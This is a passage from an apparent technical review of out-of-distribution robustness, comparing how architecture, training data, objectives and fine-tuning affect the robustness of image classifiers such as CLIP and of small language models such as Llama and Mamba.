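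The rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet. For worst-group accuracy it was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. The amount of training data remained a better guide on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.41. Because larger models often had more data, Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the ViT changed:

| Test | Average effect of a larger model | Comparisons in which it helped |
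|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 of 26 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | At most 10 of 26 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 of 26 |

Model size appears to have had no consistent effect on UrbanCars performance. Larger models did better in 12 cases and worse in 13, and the changes varied greatly, so the average is weak evidence that size is harmful. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor. Three models with 83% to 85% on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst UrbanCars group, where guessing between the two types of car would give 50%.

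More capacity can also help a network to abandon a shortcut. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained tiny transformers to say whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. As a shortcut, a network could check whether the largest number is odd or even. The researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested each network on 2,048 examples where it was always wrong. The table shows the share of 30 training runs that reached 100% on this test at some point:

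| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Strengthening the spurious correlation kept the smaller network reliant on it but helped the larger one. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it have almost no loss and stop affecting the weights, so the exceptions dominate training. In their account, a network with enough capacity can then reorganise around the true rule. The researchers observed this pattern in the training signals but did not intervene to test whether it caused the improvement.

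The 2020 theory may help to explain why the larger network did not simply memorise the exceptions. It predicts harm when the true feature is noisier than the spurious one, but here the sum always gives the right answer, so a network that learns the rule has nothing to memorise. The theory does not explain why the larger network failed in all 30 runs when the shortcut carried no information. Depth was not always an advantage either, since the one-layer and two-layer networks swapped order on one of the study's four tasks.

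### Generative and discriminative classifiers

The classifiers so far are discriminative, which means that they learn the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns how probable the input is given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label:

p(label given input) ∝ p(input given label) · p(label)

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* classifies images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a bird, the method adds noise to the image and has the model predict that noise, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". It repeats this with many noise samples and chooses the label with the lower average error. To classify text, it uses a language model and chooses the label that makes the text most probable.

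The idea is that a discriminative network can stop learning from most Waterbirds pictures once it has recognised the background. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the bird. These are the results on five shifts, where the middle column gives the best of three methods designed to counter shortcuts or imbalance:

| Test | ERM | Best specialised method | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
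| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides, new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW satellite images, later years, worst region | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments online comments, worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The researchers trained all the classifiers from random weights and chose their settings by accuracy on in-distribution data. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers were also more accurate on in-distribution data and lay on the same trend as the discriminative ones, so they showed no effective robustness. They lay above the trend on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17.

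The image comparison changes the architecture along with the objective. The diffusion model is a U-Net, a different type of CNN, with 395 million parameters, while ResNet-50 has 26 million. In the study, larger ResNets did not help on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and only one increase in size helped on FMoW. This makes size an unlikely explanation, but the largest ResNet tested, ResNet-152, is less than a sixth as large as the U-Net. Testing larger ResNets also does not separate the effect of the U-Net's design from that of its objective.

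Pre-training also contributed on Waterbirds. The diffusion model worked on images compressed by a separate pre-trained network. Replacing that network with a simple linear compression lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 61.7%, which was still far above ERM. On Camelyon17, the same change raised accuracy from 90.8% to 93.8%.

The text experiment isolates the effect of the objective better because both models had the same transformer architecture and parameter count. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 35.7% with the discriminative objective and 61.4% with the generative one, but average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. Architecture may also have mattered, because the discriminative model in the main comparison, a larger transformer of a different type, scored 53.3% on the worst group. The generative model's gain over that model is about 8 points instead of 26.

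Larger generative models did better on FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon17, however, a small model was clearly more accurate on slides from the new hospital than a model 5.5 times as large. The researchers attribute the larger model's lower accuracy to overfitting.

The advantage of generative classifiers does not extend to every shift. In CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues compared a diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet with two ViTs on about 12,000 generated pictures with increasing snow or cartoon style. The diffusion classifier's accuracy dropped by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 7 for a supervised ViT and 5 for a ViT pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The gap grew as the shift became stronger.

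The two results concern different problems. Waterbirds puts familiar birds and backgrounds in unusual combinations, and modelling the whole picture helps because the bird remains a reliable clue. Snow and cartoon style change the picture's appearance. A classifier that models the whole picture may be more sensitive to such changes, although Dünkel and colleagues did not test this explanation. Simulations in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* also show a limit to the advantage. A simple generative classifier ignored the spurious feature when the true feature was consistent, but when the true feature was noisy, it did worse than a discriminative classifier on both ordinary and minority examples.

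## Same architecture, different data or training method

Most comparisons of generative and discriminative classifiers changed the architecture along with the objective. A cleaner experiment keeps the architecture fixed and changes one part of the training method. Many of the best examples involve CLIP, a 2021 model that was far more robust than earlier image classifiers but also differed from them in its data, its objective and often its architecture.

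### CLIP and the puzzle of its robustness

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced CLIP. Earlier classifiers usually learned from pictures that people had sorted into fixed classes. CLIP learns from pictures and the text that accompanies them on the web. Because nobody has to label the pictures, OpenAI could train it on 400 million of them.

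CLIP has an image encoder, which may be a CNN or a ViT, and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector. In training, the encoders process a batch of pictures and captions and learn to make each picture's vector similar to that of its own caption and unlike those of the other captions. Researchers call this contrastive training. If s(i, j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is

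loss = −ln [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every caption j in the batch and τ is a scaling factor. Swapping the roles of pictures and captions gives a matching loss for each caption. Suppose a batch has three captions, and s/τ is 2 for the right caption and 0 for the other two. The loss is then 0.24, and it falls to 0.04 if the value for the right caption rises to 4.

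CLIP can classify pictures "zero-shot", without training on the task, by comparing each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a duck". Most ImageNet models are about 12 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, but the original CLIP models lost only about 6 points. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP models of different sizes and architectures and found no effect on robustness. This suggested that the training method was responsible, but CLIP's training was new in several ways at once.

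### Changing one factor at a time

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss. Earlier surveys had already found evidence against the number of images as the cause.

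To test the effect of the captions, the researchers needed pictures with both captions and class labels, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures from Flickr. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same encoder on the labels. On most natural shifts the two kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the original CLIP's robustness. Starting from the original CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

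In another experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC, a collection of captioned web photographs known to produce robust CLIP models. They took a ViT pretrained on about 15 million YFCC pictures with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same picture and uses no text. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP model with the same image architecture, trained on all the captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

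The prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the gain either. None of more than a hundred combinations of prompts and class names raised effective robustness more than mixing the model's answers with random guesses could. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone produced little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the source of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, by making it easy to assemble a large and varied training set. The comparisons of captions with labels are strong evidence because the images and the image encoder stayed the same, although the models were much less accurate than the original CLIP. The comparison between YFCC and ImageNet is weaker evidence because, as Shi and colleagues showed, some of the apparent effect of the data may come from the choice of in-distribution test.

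### Were the test pictures really unfamiliar?

A more varied training set could help because it teaches features that carry over to unfamiliar pictures, or because it contains pictures like those in the test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked for such pictures in LAION-400M, a web collection used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04% of them. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on the duplicated sketches and 35% on sketches with no similar training picture.

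The researchers then removed the similar pictures and retrained CLIP. They started with about 200 million pictures from LAION, with duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This made the training set as unlike ImageNet-Sketch as ImageNet is.

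The procedure deleted 8.3 million pictures and lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. On the usual trend for ImageNet models, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%. A similar deletion for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches between training and test pictures could not explain most of CLIP's robustness.

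But the deletion left many drawings in the training set. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure might remove other sketches of dogs but keep sketches of cats, and the network could still learn from those how sketches differ from photographs. A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that even after pruning the training set against six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions, such as drawings and paintings.

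This time they removed the style altogether. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They kept only pictures that the classifiers could sort with 98% precision, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained pictures of the wrong kind. The table shows CLIP models with the same ViT, objective and recipe, each trained on 57 million pictures:

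| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on them. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. On new photographs, such as those in ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION, so renditions in the training data do not explain CLIP's robustness on such photographs.

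The result changes how CLIP's high scores should be interpreted. Including drawings in the training data produced a gain of about 22 points, which is useful to someone who wants a model that recognises drawings. But drawings were then no longer out-of-distribution, so the gain is little evidence of how well the network copes with an unfamiliar style. It resembles the favourable case in the theory of Aaronson and colleagues, in which the training data cover the kinds of input in the test.

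CLIP learned something about renditions from the natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Every model had the same ViT, so the experiment cannot show whether another architecture would need even fewer. The researchers expect their findings to hold for other architectures based on earlier surveys, but they did not test this.

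### Data, loss and size on a smaller budget

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, compared several factors in one set of experiments. They built JANuS, a dataset of images from 100 ImageNet classes in which every image has both a class label and a caption. They trained more than 25 models on it from scratch for 256 epochs each, with the same augmentation. Their main measure is raw OOD accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and restricted to these 100 classes.

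The table compares a ResNet-50 with a small ViT of similar size, both trained on class labels. The two rows for ImageNet are there for comparison:

| Training data | Pictures | ResNet-50, ID | ResNet-50, OOD | ViT-S, ID | ViT-S, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures of the 100 classes | 0.12 million | 87.0% | 42.4% | 71.3% | 25.6% |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% | 82.3% | 46.4% |
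| JANuS with more YFCC pictures | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% | 87.8% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | About 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% | 94.2% | 47.4% |
| Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | Over 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% | 95.7% | 54.3% |

The ResNet-50 trained on JANuS scored 15 points higher on shifted images than the one trained on about the same number of ImageNet pictures, although it was nearly 5 points less accurate on ordinary images. This suggests that the data has a large effect when the architecture is fixed. However, the comparison is not exact, because all the JANuS pictures belong to the 100 tested classes, compared with about a tenth of ImageNet's, so the JANuS model saw far more examples of each tested class. The JANuS pictures also came from more varied sources.

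Changing the objective had less effect. Feuer and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 either on labels, with the usual classification loss, or on captions, with CLIP's contrastive loss. The two losses gave about equally accurate models on the smallest training sets, but the classification loss gave more robust models with about half a million images or more. On these 100 classes, a ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million labelled images roughly matched OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million. CLIP can also handle many other classes, so this result does not make its extra data redundant.

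Adding parameters raised accuracy under shift when there was enough data but could lower it with the smallest training sets. On JANuS, the ResNet-50 led the ViT by 19 points under shift, though it also led by 8.5 points on ordinary pictures. After pre-training on the larger ImageNet, the two were level, so an architecture's advantage can depend on the amount and kind of data. The ViT's design also mattered. With the smallest training set, the newer GC-ViT scored 39.5% under shift, compared with 25.6% for the plain ViT.

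Feuer and colleagues conclude that architecture can strongly affect robustness even when other factors are equal. They also cite two released models trained only on ImageNet: VGG-16, from 2014, scored 19.5% on ImageNet-A, and VOLO-D5, from 2021, scored 70.7%. That gap is weaker evidence because released models differ in training method as well as architecture.

### Algorithms for unseen domains

Researchers can also change how a network learns from the same data. In domain generalisation, a network trains on several sources, or domains, and is tested on one it has not seen. The PACS dataset, for example, contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven classes, so a network might train on three of these styles and be tested on the fourth. Researchers have designed many algorithms to find features that work in every training domain, hoping that these features will also work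 in a new one.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight such algorithms on seven data sets. They gave every algorithm the same architecture, a pre-trained ResNet-50 (or a small CNN for images of digits), the same augmentation and 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. The table shows average OOD accuracy under three ways of choosing the settings:

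| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Pictures from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM by a full percentage point. The best one in the first row, CORAL, matches the mean and covariance of the network's features across domains. Several others did worse than ERM, including group DRO, at 65.5%.

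The objective had one large effect that is lost in the average, on Colored MNIST. In one of this dataset's three domains, the link between colour and label is the reverse of that in the other two. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on that domain and used some of its images to choose the settings, ERM scored 30.0%. Invariant risk minimisation, which seeks features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain, scored 65.2%. When they chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, both methods scored about 10%, because colour predicts the label well in those domains. An objective designed to ignore a spurious feature can help, but choosing settings on in-distribution data may discard the benefit, as Teney and colleagues warned.

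The training recipe helps explain why earlier papers reported larger advantages over ERM. In this study, ERM outperformed every previously published result on four data sets. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with the previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their stronger augmentation and careful tuning contributed. They also used a ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18, so part of the improvement may come from architecture.

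### Choosing a different pre-trained model

Replacing the pre-trained network makes a much larger difference than replacing the algorithm. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, fine-tuned 100 pre-trained models with ERM. They compared the best with ResNet-50 results from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Each row gives OOD accuracy on a single unseen domain:

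| Data set and unseen domain | ResNet-50, ERM | ResNet-50, best algorithm | Best pre-trained model, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, art | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet, clip art | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS, photographs from VOC2007 | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

The best algorithm added 1 to 2 points to ERM, while the best model added 6 to 25. How much of that larger gain comes from architecture cannot be determined from the table, because the models differed in layer type, size and pre-training data. The best model was a large ViT (base-size for VLCS) pre-trained on the larger ImageNet, which has about 14 million images. It replaced a much smaller CNN pre-trained on standard ImageNet.

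Other comparisons in the study vary fewer factors. Pre-training the same ConvNeXt or ViT architecture on more images lowered OOD error. Larger models also did better in almost every family, with error falling roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. At similar sizes, ViTs and ConvNeXts tended to beat ResNets and EfficientNets, although their pre-training recipes also differed. Because ID and OOD accuracy rose together across the models, these differences in raw accuracy are not evidence of effective robustness.

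The study also tests the effect of the pre-training recipe alone, using ResNets. One set of newer recipes, with longer training and more augmentation, raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by more than 5 points. But after fine-tuning, networks trained with these recipes often did worse on unseen domains than the original ResNets. Networks trained with another modern recipe, from the torchvision software library, consistently did better than the originals. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that the less successful recipes made the networks fit ImageNet too closely, perhaps because of the loss function or optimiser, but the recipes differ in too many ways to tell.

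The evidence on pre-training objectives is mixed for a similar reason. In this study, supervised pre-training with strong augmentation gave higher OOD accuracy than the self-supervised methods DINO and MAE, but in CNS-Bench both outperformed an older supervised ViT. Whether labels help therefore depends partly on the rest of the training recipe.

### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Effective robustness can change during fine-tuning even when the architecture and pre-training stay the same. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned ResNets on ImageNet after pre-training on Google's JFT images, and tested them after every epoch. Effective robustness rose and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning, it had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started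 from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

Effective robustness fell while ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising, because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the usual trend predicts. Stopping training when effective robustness peaked would give a network that is unusually robust for its ID accuracy but has lower OOD accuracy than the fully trained one. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high ID accuracy, and none succeeded.

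The pattern did not depend much on the learning rate, loss function or optimiser, or on whether fine-tuning changed all the layers or only the last. Larger and more varied pre-training sets gave higher peaks, though the benefit levelled off for the largest sets. Bigger networks also had higher peaks. Architecture therefore affected effective robustness here, but only in pre-trained networks.

These experiments also suggest that CLIP owes some of its effective robustness to the absence of ImageNet training. The researchers matched JFT classes to ImageNet classes so that a ResNet trained on JFT's labels could classify ImageNet pictures without fine-tuning. This ResNet had about as much effective robustness as zero-shot CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. A CLIP model with a final layer trained on ImageNet had no effective robustness. This explanation agrees with the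 finding that captions are unnecessary.

Fine-tuning can raise or lower accuracy under shift, depending on the pre-training data. In the data-budget study, fine-tuning the ResNet-50 on the 100 ImageNet classes lowered its OOD accuracy from 53.8% to 49.9% after pre-training on the larger ImageNet, but raised it from 50.5% to 56.4% after pre-training on standard ImageNet alone. The ViT's OOD accuracy also fell in the first case and rose in the second.

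*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares the OOD robustness of seven fine-tuning methods, each applied to six training domains. Training only a final layer gave the lowest score, 61%, and changing every weight gave the highest, 73%. The other methods differed little from one another. The choice of fine-tuning data mattered about as much as the choice of method, with scores of 64% for models fine-tuned on real photographs and 73% for those fine-tuned on infographics. Part of that difference may arise because each model was tested on the remaining domains, and photographs are probably easier for a pre-trained model than drawings.

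### What pre-training leaves for fine-tuning to do

Modern domain generalisation methods often start from CLIP, which makes it hard to tell whether a better score comes from the method or from the pre-training. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by measuring how well CLIP matched each test picture to its correct label before fine-tuning. This measure, called the alignment score, is the similarity between the picture's vector and the label's vector.

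The score strongly predicted whether a model would classify the picture correctly after fine-tuning on other domains. Accuracy was close to perfect for pictures with high alignment and could be almost zero for those with low alignment. Similarity to the nearest picture in LAION-400M, the measure from the 2023 pruning experiment, predicted accuracy much less well. A similar training picture may not help much if the network did not learn to connect it with the right word.

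Teterwak and colleagues divided five standard data sets into well-aligned and poorly aligned pictures. On the well-aligned pictures, recent methods sometimes outperformed a model trained on the test domain. On the poorly aligned ones, every method did badly, and CLIPood, a recent method, did slightly worse than two older methods combined. Most of the apparent progress in fine-tuning methods was therefore on pictures that the pre-trained model already handled well.

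Alignment does not explain why the pre-trained model recognizes some pictures better than others. A low alignment score could reflect too few relevant training pictures, captions that did not name the object, or an architecture poorly suited to learning the connection between pictures and text. The split used only one pre-trained model, a CLIP with a base-size ViT. Separating these causes would require training several architectures on the same captioned pictures and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

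## Language models trained from scratch on controlled data

Researchers have also run large-scale matched comparisons of small language models, training different architectures from random weights on the same text. A language model predicts each token from the text before it. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5%, and a loss of 4 to 1.8%, so lower is better.

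### Predicting one loss from another

As a language model grows or trains for longer, its losses on many kinds of text fall together. One can plot its loss on one dataset against its loss on another and fit a curve. Researchers call this relation loss-to-loss scaling. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six collections of web text, mathematics or code. They found that the curves follow a shifted power law:

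L_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on datasets x and y. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses this kind of model could reach on x and y with unlimited parameters and unlimited text from its training source. K sets the scale of the curve, and the exponent κ sets its bend.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that E_x is 2, E_y is 3 and K is 1. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line, and a fall in L_x from 3 to 2.5 lowers L_y from 4 to 3.5. If κ is 2, the same fall lowers L_y from 4 to 3.25, but a further fall from 2.5 to 2 lowers it by only 0.25. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found such diminishing returns when they tested models on code after training them on text with little or no code. On multiple-choice tasks κ was usually below 1, so equal improvements in training loss brought larger gains as that loss fell.

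E_y also limits how far more parameters or more of the same text can lower the loss. It was often well above the loss that a model could reach by training on dataset y directly. But E_x and E_y are hard to estimate, and the fits are noisier at high losses. All 528 models used one transformer architecture, OLMo, so the experiment did not test whether another architecture would follow the same curve.

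### Changing one factor at a time

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), using the same logic as the surveys of image models. A new design has effective robustness only if it produces a lower curve.

The researchers trained Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model, on three collections: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (cleaned web text) and a version of The Pile (a mixture of many sources) without copyrighted material. The models had 59 to 420 million parameters, with three widths and three depths for each architecture. The researchers also varied the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the context length (1,024 to 3,076 tokens), the learning rate and its schedule, and weight decay. They also included existing released models with up to 20 billion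 parameters. For the test tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answer.

The area between two designs' fitted curves measures how much they differ. Changing the training data gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture gave 0.02, as did changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings. Changing the tokenizer gave 0.01. Even removing duplicates from The Pile moved the curve slightly.

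The measured effect of training data depends partly on the choice of axes. The main plots use loss on FineWeb-Edu as the horizontal axis for every model, although this text is in-distribution only for models trained on it. Shi and colleagues found that such a choice can change which image models look robust. Changing the training data still shifted the curves when Mayilvahanan and colleagues used loss on C4 instead. The comparison of Llama with Mamba avoids the problem because both were trained on the same text.

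### Llama and Mamba side by side

The paper also compares individual models after about 8 billion tokens of training. These are the results for the larger pair, with about 420 million parameters each:

| Training data | Model | Loss on new text from the same source | Average loss on text from five sources | Average loss on five test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
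| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

When trained on the same data, Mamba and Llama differ in test loss by 0.16 on FineWeb-Edu, 0.02 on The Pile and 0.03 on C4. Changing the training set changes the loss by up to 0.87 for Mamba and 0.74 for Llama. The largest gap between architectures is about a fifth of the gap between the best and worst training sets.

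The FineWeb-Edu models don't fit a single shared curve perfectly. Llama has lower average loss than Mamba on general text but higher loss on the test tasks. Most of Mamba's advantage on those tasks comes from two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. The same reversal appears in a smaller pair of about 366 million parameters, where the test losses are 4.18 for Mamba and 4.36 for Llama, so it may not be an accident of one training run.

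Llama, however, does better on text from The Pile. When both architectures trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4, Llama had the lower loss there in all four comparisons, by 0.08 to 0.17, although the two models had almost equal losses on text from their training source. These differences are small, but which architecture does better depends on the shift, as the theory of built-in structure would predict.

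Much of the gap between datasets comes from one task, a collection of exam questions called MMLU. The larger Mamba's loss on MMLU was 2.14 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 5.04 after training on C4. Without MMLU, the largest gap between datasets shrinks to 0.44 for Mamba and 0.25 for Llama, while the gap between architectures on FineWeb-Edu is 0.17. MMLU loss was also unstable. With FineWeb-Edu, it fell by 1.12 from the smaller Mamba to the larger one, while no other task's loss fell by more than 0.15. The fitted curves are better evidence for the effect of data than this table because they use hundreds of checkpoints and nine test sets.

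### How far the result extends

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an architecture for training efficiency without harming performance on other tasks, and they think other architectures or larger models are unlikely to behave differently. However, the models they trained themselves were small, with at most about 20 training tokens per parameter.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports the finding on size. Its models had 14 to 600 million parameters and trained either on repeated passes through the same text or on paraphrases of it. For each task, plotting performance against validation loss put all the models on one curve. But *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reported that larger models did better on other tasks than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss. The differences were clearest when the loss was close to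 the lowest achievable, which small models trained briefly may not reach.

The choice of measure also matters, because loss on the correct answer changes smoothly even when a model cannot do the task. Mamba never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, for example, yet its loss followed the power law. Two models can therefore share a loss curve on a task that neither can perform. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how pre-training loss predicts task performance and found a close linear fit in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

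### Sparse models at equal loss

Llama and Mamba are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Experiments with these models show that architecture can matter even when the data and the pre-training loss are the same.

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained dense and mixture-of-experts transformers on the same mixture of about 65 billion tokens. At equal validation loss, the mixture-of-experts models did better than the dense models on questions about world knowledge and about equally well on commonsense reasoning. Dense and mixture-of-experts models trained separately on mathematics also performed about equally on mathematical problems. The training mixtures included practice questions from the test tasks,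 so the shift was milder than in most robustness tests.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a fixed collection of 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256. Adding experts kept lowering training loss and validation loss, and loss on trivia questions also fell. At equal training loss, the error rate on trivia questions hardly depended on sparsity, the share of experts inactive for each token. On mathematical word problems, however, task loss fell and then rose as training loss continued to improve. Models with more active parameters reached a lower minimum task loss on these problems.

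At equal loss, Jelassi and colleagues found that the architectures differed in knowledge, whereas Nakamura and colleagues found that they differed in reasoning. In both studies, sparser models were better at recalling facts, relative to how well they reasoned. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller exception to the common trend. At equal loss, sparsity made no difference on language understanding, commonsense or world knowledge, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension.

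Changing the training setup can also make models reason worse than expected from their training loss. Nakamura and colleagues found this when they kept the number of experts fixed and changed the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights. Such a gap therefore does not by itself show that architecture is the cause.

### What an average loss can hide

An architecture can also have a weakness that barely affects its average loss. Linear-attention models, like Mamba, compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size state, while ordinary softmax attention can access each one directly. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) describes how this compression saves computation but limits the recall of earlier details.

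*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) separates tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier passage. One group is rare tokens that had already followed the same text at least 512 tokens earlier. With standard training, four linear-attention designs had losses 0.52 to 0.85 higher than softmax attention on these tokens. When the earlier passage was closer, the gap was 0.13 to 0.24.

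Two changes to the training method, used together, lowered the loss of all four designs to slightly below that of softmax attention with standard training. But softmax attention also improved with the new training and kept a lead of 0.32 to 0.47 on the distant passages. Training therefore had a large effect on recall and narrowed the difference between architectures, but did not eliminate it.

The questions in *LLMs on the Line* are mostly short, so they rarely require recall over such distances. They also don't test whether a model can apply a rule to inputs longer than those in training, where architectures can differ much more.

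### Training methods that leave the curve

Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out two possible exceptions. Some released models did not lie on the curves of the researchers' own models, although they had the same type of architecture and the same training data. The released models used weight tying, in which the network uses one set of weights both to represent incoming tokens and to predict the next one. The researchers suggest that this explains the difference, but they did not test it. Under the definitions used here, weight tying is part of the architecture.

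The other exception is gradual growth in depth. Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, began with a shallow transformer and trained it for a while. They then inserted a copy of its middle block of layers and continued training, repeating these steps until the network reached full depth. The final architecture and the data were the same as in ordinary training:

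| Parameters | Training | Validation loss | Questions answered from memory | Mathematical word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2% | 27.1% |
| 2 billion | Gradual growth | 1.929 | 15.7% | 38.2% |
| 8 billion | Ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| 8 billion | Gradual growth | 1.844 | 21.8% | 43.1% |

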